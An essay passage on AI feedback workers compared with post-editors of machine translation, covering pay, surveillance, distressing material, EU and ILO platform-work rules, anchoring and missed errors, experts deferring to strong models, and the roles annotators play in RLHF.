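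Feedback workers may also be training their replacements. According to internal documents seen by *WIRED*, GlobalLogic seemed to be using raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. About half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and over a third thought AI would replace their own. The union's survey may have attracted dissatisfied workers, and their beliefs aren't evidence that they will be replaced. But the fear is reasonable, because developers already use models for much of the routine comparison that people used to do.

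In July 2025, *Business Insider* reported that xAI had told the people training Grok to install software that tracked the websites and applications they used during working hours. Some would have had to install it on their own computers. A company has legitimate reasons to check that remote staff are working and keeping its data safe. However, such software may record a rater as idle while they spend ten minutes thinking about a difficult answer, and the rater may feel pressure to click sooner.

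Many workers also don't know what they are working on. In 2023, the journalist Josh Dzieza described annotators labelling data for projects with meaningless code names, without knowing who the client was or what the system would do. Secrecy can protect a developer's plans, but it keeps workers from deciding whether they object to the purpose. It also makes it harder for them to describe their experience to a future employer, and confidentiality agreements can discourage them from discussing problems with colleagues or family.

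The work has attractions too. One American annotator told Dzieza that she enjoyed her job of talking to a chatbot for seven hours a day and choosing the better of its answers. The conversations covered science-fiction novels, mathematical paradoxes and children's riddles. A 2019 study of online freelancers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa by Alex Wood and colleagues, based on 107 interviews and a survey, found that online platforms tended to offer flexibility, autonomy and varied, complex tasks, but that the work could also bring isolation, unsocial hours and exhaustion. These freelancers did many kinds of work, not only AI training. For someone with caring duties or no good local employer, the flexibility may outweigh many of the drawbacks.

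### Distressing material

To make a model refuse harmful requests, developers need examples of harmful text and images, and people often have to read, label or write them. Raters can also come across such material in ordinary tasks when a user has asked for it.

*The Guardian* reported in September 2025 on a technical writer from Texas who had accepted a job as a "writing analyst" at GlobalLogic, expecting to write. Instead, the job was to rate and moderate AI output, some of it violent or sexual. The writer had received no warning and signed no consent form, and described anxiety and panic attacks from having to complete dozens of tasks a day in about ten minutes each. Because the writer faced both distressing material and time pressure, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to these symptoms.

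The same year, the labour rights organization Equidem published interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It documented more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health, including depression and post-traumatic stress. Contractors for Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, sued the company in California in January 2025. They alleged that working with prompts about violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically and that the company had failed to protect them.

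These accounts leave little doubt that the work can hurt people. They don't show how often it does, because investigators and lawyers look for people with problems, and because Equidem's interviews combined moderators, who may see disturbing content all day, with labellers, who may seldom see it. A worker who compares recipes or corrects computer code faces a very different risk. A company could estimate the risk for each type of task by giving new workers a standard mental health questionnaire before they start and at intervals afterwards, and letting independent researchers analyse the answers.

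Companies can take simple precautions before those results are in. They can warn applicants about the material, ask for their consent, limit daily exposure and pay for confidential counselling. They can also let workers skip a distressing task without losing pay or access to other work, because otherwise those who most need the money will be the least able to refuse.

### What the EU directive covers

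Outsourcing can make it unclear who has to take these precautions. Google told *WIRED* that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for the raters' working conditions. Many other feedback workers are officially self-employed, so they have no employer.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses part of this problem. *Zero for 27* (2026), on the blog Thoughts of a European, explains that the directive's main measure is a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describes other rights, including information about automated systems and human review of significant decisions.

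The directive applies to paid work that a platform organizes using automated monitoring or decision-making, online or in a particular place, so it isn't limited to drivers and couriers. It would probably cover a company that recruits freelance raters, assigns them tasks by software and removes them when their scores fall, but probably not a translation agency whose project managers offer jobs by email. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, note that management by algorithm has spread to translation, so some post-editors should benefit too.

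Several of the directive's rules are well suited to the problems of feedback workers. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. They must explain account suspensions in writing and provide a private way for workers to contact one another. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

A freelance rater's claim to be an employee is less certain. The rater's freedom to choose hours and refuse tasks suggests self-employment, while time limits, detailed instructions and hidden tests suggest control. National courts will have to weigh these facts.

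The directive covers only work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so a rater in Lisbon who works for a Californian company may have these rights, but a rater in Nairobi who works for a French one doesn't. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reports that only four did so in time. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Where a country hasn't adopted its law, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

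### What the global convention covers

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a global treaty, the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026). It defines a platform worker as anyone who does paid work that a digital labour platform organizes or facilitates, online or in person, whatever their employment status. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) names data labelling and content moderation among the work the treaty covers.

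The treaty also defines intermediaries, including companies in a subcontracting chain between a platform and a worker. That matters for AI training, where several companies can stand between the developer and the rater. Governments that ratify the treaty must protect workers' right to organize and bargain collectively, and must take steps to prevent occupational diseases and "any other injuries" to workers' health. This wording seems broad enough to include psychological harm from distressing material, though the article on health doesn't name it.

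The protection has large gaps. Governments may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they first consult employers and unions and give reasons. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that the treaty neither bans self-employment nor requires a particular employment status. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* (2026) adds that the treaty does not settle the disputes over pay and social protection.

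The treaty also binds only the countries that ratify it, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists no date for its entry into force (*Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, 2026). The vote to adopt it was 406 to 8. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a note by the employment law firm Littler, reports that the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, voted against it.

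The table applies these rules to five typical cases. The answers are tentative because courts have hardly begun to interpret them.

| Worker | EU directive | ILO treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance rater in the EU whose tasks are assigned by software | Probably covered once national law is in place | Covered if the country ratifies |
| Rater in the EU employed by an outsourcing company | Already has ordinary employment rights; extra rights if a platform organizes the work | Probably covered if the country ratifies and a platform organizes the work |
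| Freelance rater in Kenya working for an EU company | Not covered | Covered if Kenya ratifies |
| Freelance rater in the United States | Not covered | Not covered unless the United States ratifies |
| Post-editor in the EU who gets jobs from an agency by email | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

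## Whether findings about translators apply to AI feedback workers

Researchers have studied people who correct machine translations for decades, but they have studied AI feedback workers much less. Using the translators' experience to predict the feedback workers' is an argument by analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Correcting machine drafts changed translators' output and working lives.
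2. Features of the task and its terms caused the change.
3. Feedback work shares those features.
4. Feedback workers should therefore expect similar changes.

The argument needs all three premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the argument has about a 51% chance of being sound (0.8³). At 95% each, the chance is about 86%. The conclusion could be true even if a premise fails, because feedback workers could have similar problems for other reasons. Some findings about translators also support the premises much better than others, so the argument may work for a text's style but fail for a worker's income.

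### What changed for translators, and why

The evidence is strongest for how machine drafts affect the translated text. Green and colleagues chose at random which sentences each translator would post-edit, so differences between translators can't explain why post-edited versions were closer to the drafts than unaided translations were. This effect may not always occur, since Castaldo and colleagues found about as many creative solutions with GPT-4 drafts as without them.

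Post-editors also follow guidelines to keep as much of the draft as possible, but starting from a draft seems to be enough to cause the effect without them. Participants in the experiment by Baumler and colleagues had no such rule and were trying to make an AI draft sound like themselves, yet their texts stayed closer to the AI's style than to their own.

It is harder to show that correcting drafts changed translators' working lives. Sakamoto and colleagues found that translators who did more post-editing felt their work fitted their skills less well, but a single survey can't separate cause from effect. Penet and colleagues attribute the growing strain on British freelancers to economic and organizational developments as well as technology. Demand has also changed. Freelance Informer reports that Slator, a company that covers the language industry, surveyed 260 linguists. More than half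 of the freelance translators said they had received fewer requests over the past year, and they mostly blamed AI.

Fewer requests and lower rates both reduce income, but only the lower rates come from correcting drafts. Suppose a translator used to translate 400,000 words a year at €0.10 a word, earning €40,000. Post-editing now makes up 27% of the work, which lowers the average rate to €0.089, and the volume falls to 320,000 words. Income drops to about €28,500. At the old volume it would be €35,600, so the lower rate alone accounts for €4,400 of the €11,500 loss. A feedback worker could face either a similar discount or the loss of a project without the other.

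Pay and working conditions for post-editing also vary. Many Swiss translators charge by the hour for it, and in one experiment professional translators preferred an interactive system that gave them more control. Findings about translators' welfare should therefore apply only to feedback workers with similar pay and conditions.

### How similar feedback work is

Feedback workers who edit answers read a machine's wording before they find their own, as post-editors do. In most feedback tasks, as in post-editing, accepting a fluent text takes seconds, while checking it can take many minutes. Workers therefore seem likely to anchor on the machine's wording when they edit answers, and to miss errors in most kinds of feedback work.

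The terms of work are often similar too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Communications Workers of America, 2025) lists unclear evaluation criteria, time pressure, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work among the problems of data workers in the United States. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report accusing the platform Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work, then underpaying and tracking them. These are complaints and accusations, and they don't measure how common the problems are.

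Pay varies far more among AI feedback workers than among the translators in the Belgian and Swiss surveys. 404 Media reports that Kenyan data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day, while The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Larsonneur, in *Visibility as value*, describes the labour behind language systems as mostly low-skilled, crowdsourced and poorly paid. That may fit most of this labour but not the specialists whom developers now hire for difficult tasks. Predictions about welfare therefore need to be made for a specific type of contract, while predictions about anchoring can apply to both groups.

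### Checking without a source text

Translators can check a machine draft against its source text, but many AI answers have no source text. Findings about translators might therefore seem to have little relevance to the people who check those answers.

But the lack of a source text could weaken anchoring, because it gives an editor more freedom to depart from the draft, though people editing their own wedding vows evidently still anchored on it. It also makes errors harder to confirm, so feedback workers should miss at least as many as translators do in equally fluent text. Computer code is an exception, because a worker can run it and see whether it works.

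Rubric graders do have something to check against, but a rubric is someone's attempt to describe a good answer in advance, so it is less dependable than a source text, which determines what the translation should mean. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research, applied its rubrics to papers and manuscripts that the task authors had supplied as references. Many received full marks, but one original paper scored only 50%, and two references failed a compulsory criterion. A grader who follows a rubric exactly could therefore reject work that an expert considers good. The rubrics were not necessarily wrong, because a paper can fail when the task asks for something it didn't set out to do.

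### Comparing instead of editing

A feedback worker who chooses between two answers writes no text, so findings about the vocabulary and sentence structure of post-editese don't apply to this task. Findings about missed errors might apply, because the worker still has to notice what is wrong.

A second answer can alert an AI feedback worker to a possible error. If one answer recommends hot water and the other warm water, the worker knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check. A post-editor who sees only one draft doesn't get this warning.

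How often this helps depends on whether the two answers tend to share mistakes. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of getting a particular fact wrong. If the mistakes are independent, both answers are wrong in 4% of pairs and exactly one is wrong in 32%. The answers therefore differ in 32 of every 36 pairs that contain the error, or 89%. Now suppose that both answers come from the same model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both are wrong rises to:

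0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

Exactly one answer is wrong in 2 × (0.20 − 0.12) = 16% of pairs. The answers now differ in only 16 of every 28 pairs that contain the error, or 57%. Developers could make errors easier to notice by pairing answers from different models, if the models don't make the same mistakes.

### Several raters for one answer

One person usually post-edits a text, sometimes followed by a reviser, while a developer can ask several people to rate the same answer. Extra raters catch some errors that one person would miss. But they help much less if they all follow the same wrong suggestion, as the earlier voting example showed, and less than expected if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, even when nobody sees a suggestion.

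Suppose three raters each miss half of the errors. If every error is equally hard to find, all three miss 0.5³ = 12.5% of them. But suppose half of the errors are obvious, so each rater misses only 10% of them, and the other half are subtle, so each misses 90%. Every rater still misses 50% overall, but the share that all three miss is:

(0.1³ + 0.9³)/2 = 36.5%

Nearly all the remaining errors are subtle. A fourth rater with the same knowledge would reduce the share to about 33%. A rater who knew the subject better might reduce it much more.

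Using several raters should therefore lead to fewer missed errors than in post-editing, but it may not eliminate them. It also helps little when workers edit answers, because a developer can't average three rewrites the way it can average three scores.

### Workers who never had a craft

Many translators trained for years to write translations and now spend part of their time correcting machine drafts, which can feel like a loss. A feedback worker who took the job for extra income may not feel that loss. Findings about translators' professional identity probably don't apply to that worker, and findings about their fear of losing skills may not either.

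Much feedback work now goes to people who already had a craft. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes workers including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) covers reporters who have taken such work.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya, a former freelance journalist who moved into content marketing and lost that work because of ChatGPT. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, hired her to write ideal answers to sample questions, along with detailed criteria for judging answers. She enjoyed the work, thought the pay was good and said it felt like having a real job. She was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when the project stopped, two days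 after she started. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over.

Whether AI training improved Katya's welfare depends on what she would otherwise have been doing. A translator whose client switches to machine drafts would otherwise have had better-paid translation work from the same client. Katya had already lost her old job to AI, so her alternative was unemployment. AI training was insecure, but it left her better off than that. A survey that measured only her satisfaction with AI training would miss the earlier job loss.

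### Translators who train AI

Translators who have both corrected machine drafts and done AI feedback work could provide the most direct comparison. Some are already moving between the two jobs. Members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting mentioned work for AI developers in their survey comments, and NVIDIA recruited HelpSteer3 annotators through a translation company. According to Freelance Informer, the Slator survey found growing demand for linguists to annotate training data for language models.

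Many translators had contributed to AI training long before they applied for AI feedback jobs, and a translator can do so without ever taking one. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, explains that translation memories are useful training data because they match each source sentence with its translation.

These sources show that the two labour markets overlap, but they don't compare how the same people fare in both. A researcher could ask translators who do both kinds of work to correct translations and chatbot answers containing planted errors of similar difficulty. If those who miss the most errors in one task also miss the most in the other, tests designed for post-editors could help AI developers choose raters. The same translators could record their hours, pay and satisfaction after each job. That would show whether differences in their welfare come from the work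 itself or from their general situation, though translators who choose AI training may like it more than those who avoid it.

### When the draft is better than its corrector

The person correcting a draft is no longer always more reliable than the draft, though most studies of post-editing assume so. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the answers. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access solved 49.

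At first, the researchers thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

An expert who deferred to Astra would have been right on those problems. Deferring to a weaker agent would have been a mistake, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. On one four-dimensional problem, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas valid for five dimensions, an error that Chandra and colleagues say would have been obvious to an expert.

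To see when deferring pays, let *m* be the chance that the model is right and *h* the chance that the person is. If their mistakes are independent, then:

chance that only the model is right = m × (1 − h)

chance that only the person is right = h × (1 − m)

Always accepting the model's answer is more accurate than always keeping the person's if *m* is greater than *h*. Suppose the expert's first solution is right 90% of the time. Over 100 problems, an agent with Astra's accuracy (98%) would be the only one right about 9.8 times, and the expert would be the only one right about 1.8 times. With DeepSeek's accuracy (54%), those figures would be 5.4 for the agent and 41.4 for the expert.

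How far an expert should defer to a model depends on its accuracy on the type of question at hand. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to an equation and had a solution that depended partly on bending the terms of the question. Without web access, it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. An expert who knew about these weaknesses could defer to Astra on routine calculations and be more sceptical when it declares a problem unsolvable.

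Deferring to the model can make a label useless for training even when it makes the label more accurate. In the 98% example, a rater who always accepts the model's answer never reports an error, so the developer learns nothing about the 2% of problems the model gets wrong. An expert who works independently disagrees with the model on about 12 problems in 100. If the two never give the same wrong answer, rechecking those 12 problems will reveal both of the model's errors and all ten of the expert's.

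Chandra and colleagues effectively did this by asking the experts to look again. The second look isn't fully independent if the expert has already seen the model's answer, but a physicist can redo a calculation line by line. A judgment about tone or creativity would be harder to recheck without being swayed by the model's answer.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when experts reviewed six physics benchmarks. Of 308 error cases, they attributed 194 to flawed questions or reference answers, 95 to grading mistakes and 19 to the model. In one grading mistake, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the answer key's √6P/18.

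For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions where graders had rejected all of the model's answers, so they could not find wrong answers that graders had accepted. They could also see the model's answers, which may have made them more willing to conclude that the answer key was wrong. Still, Ansari and colleagues are right to warn that training on flawed feedback can penalize correct reasoning. An answer key works like a suggested label, and a rater who trusts an incorrect key will reject a correct answer.

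### Specialists, translators and linguists

Knowing when to disagree with a draft depends partly on knowing its subject. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, language-technology specialists correcting research abstracts from their own field made roughly twice as many changes as translators and linguists did. In drafts from DeepL, for example, the specialists made 13.8 edits per 100 words, compared with 7.1 for the other group.

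The researchers then examined the errors in 24 abstracts that both groups had edited. The table shows what happened to the errors in the machine drafts, along with those the editors added.

| Outcome | Specialists | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Draft errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Draft errors left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| New errors in wording that had been correct | 33 | 26 |
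| All errors in the finished texts | 131 | 190 |

The specialists left 19% of the draft errors untouched (68 of 353), compared with 37% for the other group (131 of 358). They also introduced slightly more errors of their own, but far too few to cancel the benefit.

Subject knowledge may not explain the whole difference, since the researchers had encouraged the specialists to edit abstracts of their own papers. The four translators and linguists may also have followed the post-editing rule to change no more than necessary. The translators' and linguists' texts were more faithful to the source's meaning, while the specialists' remaining errors more often included omissions and overly literal wording.

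This gives developers a reason to hire subject specialists for technical answers, but not to rely on them alone. A translator or editor could check the specialist's version for missing content and unclear wording. It would be worth testing specialists on other people's work before assuming that they will leave only half as many errors uncorrected. Even people who know a problem well can make mistakes, as the physicists learned when Astra's answers helped them find errors in their own solutions.

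### What the rater is there to do

Whether anchoring does harm also depends on why a developer asks for a person's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide themselves. In the evidence role, they provide independent information about facts or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

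Suppose a chatbot's answer quotes a popular song that contains an offensive word. Without help, 40 of 100 raters would call the answer offensive. With the suggested label "offensive" on screen, 60 do. The suggestion has moved 20 raters, but the harm depends on their role:

- **Extension:** If the company's policy counts the answer as offensive, the suggestion has brought 20 more raters into line with it, which is what the company wanted. If the suggestion misreads the policy, the designers can overrule the result.
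- **Evidence:** If the company wants to know how many people find the answer offensive, the right figure was 40%. The suggestion has spoiled the measurement, and adding more raters who see it won't help.
- **Authority:** If the raters are a representative panel deciding by majority whether the chatbot may quote the song, the suggestion has reversed their decision. The company that supplied it has in effect made the choice, while appearing to leave it to the public.

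The harm to a panel's authority doesn't depend on whether quoting the song is right or wrong. Coyne argues that when a company describes annotators as independent but keeps control of their judgments, responsibility can appear to shift from the company to them.

The roles also call for different quality checks. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their judgments to help select annotators. Coyne counts this as extension, so the test makes sense there. The same test would be a poor way to choose a panel that represents the public, because it would exclude people for disagreeing with the company.

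Post-editors mostly work in the first two roles. When they apply a client's word list, they extend the client's judgment, and when they decide whether *heißem* means hot or warm, they provide evidence about a fact. Clients don't ask them to decide on behalf of the public. Translation research can help predict whether a suggestion will change a panel's votes, but it is little help in judging whether the resulting decision is legitimate.

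Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and giving annotators the role that suits each one. A developer could therefore show suggested labels to raters who apply its style rules, but hide them from raters who report their own views or represent the public. When raters check facts, it could show them evidence without a verdict, which worked best on difficult items for Jain and colleagues.

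### Predictions for four feedback tasks

The predictions below give the direction of each effect, not its size. Confidence is highest where someone has already tested a similar task outside translation. It is lowest for rubric grading, where the prediction relies on a small result from translators who saw error highlights. The last row covers working conditions in all four tasks.

| Task | Prediction | Translation evidence | Direct test | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
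|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Edited answers stay closer to the draft than answers written unaided | Green and colleagues found this in three languages | Baumler and colleagues found it for style in personal writing, though not with paid feedback workers | High | Edited answers are no closer to the draft than unaided answers by similar people |
| Comparing | Raters miss more errors in fluent, confident answers | Scourneau and De Faria Pires found that students left 71% of errors untouched in an idiomatic draft and 49% in a literal one | Hosking and colleagues found it for confident answers, but raters judged each answer separately | Moderate | Raters prefer a wrong answer no more often when it is the more confident of the two |
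| Scoring | Suggested error marks or labels pull judgments towards the machine's and increase agreement | Zouhar and colleagues found lower scores and more agreement with GPT-4's error marks | Schroeder and colleagues found it for categories, but not for numerical scores | High for categories, moderate for scores | Withholding suggestions from a random share of items makes no difference |
| Rubric grading | Graders overlook serious faults that the rubric doesn't mention | In QE4PE, three of six translators with a trained model's highlights removed unmarked invented content; all six without highlights did | No close equivalent | Low | Graders with a rubric find planted faults outside it as often as graders without one |
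| All four | Workers with less control over time limits, tools and task choice are less satisfied | Sakamoto and colleagues found low control among translators, and lower control among those who did more post-editing | Communications Workers of America list lack of control among data workers' problems, but without a comparison group | Moderate | Workers randomly given more control are no more satisfied at the same pay |
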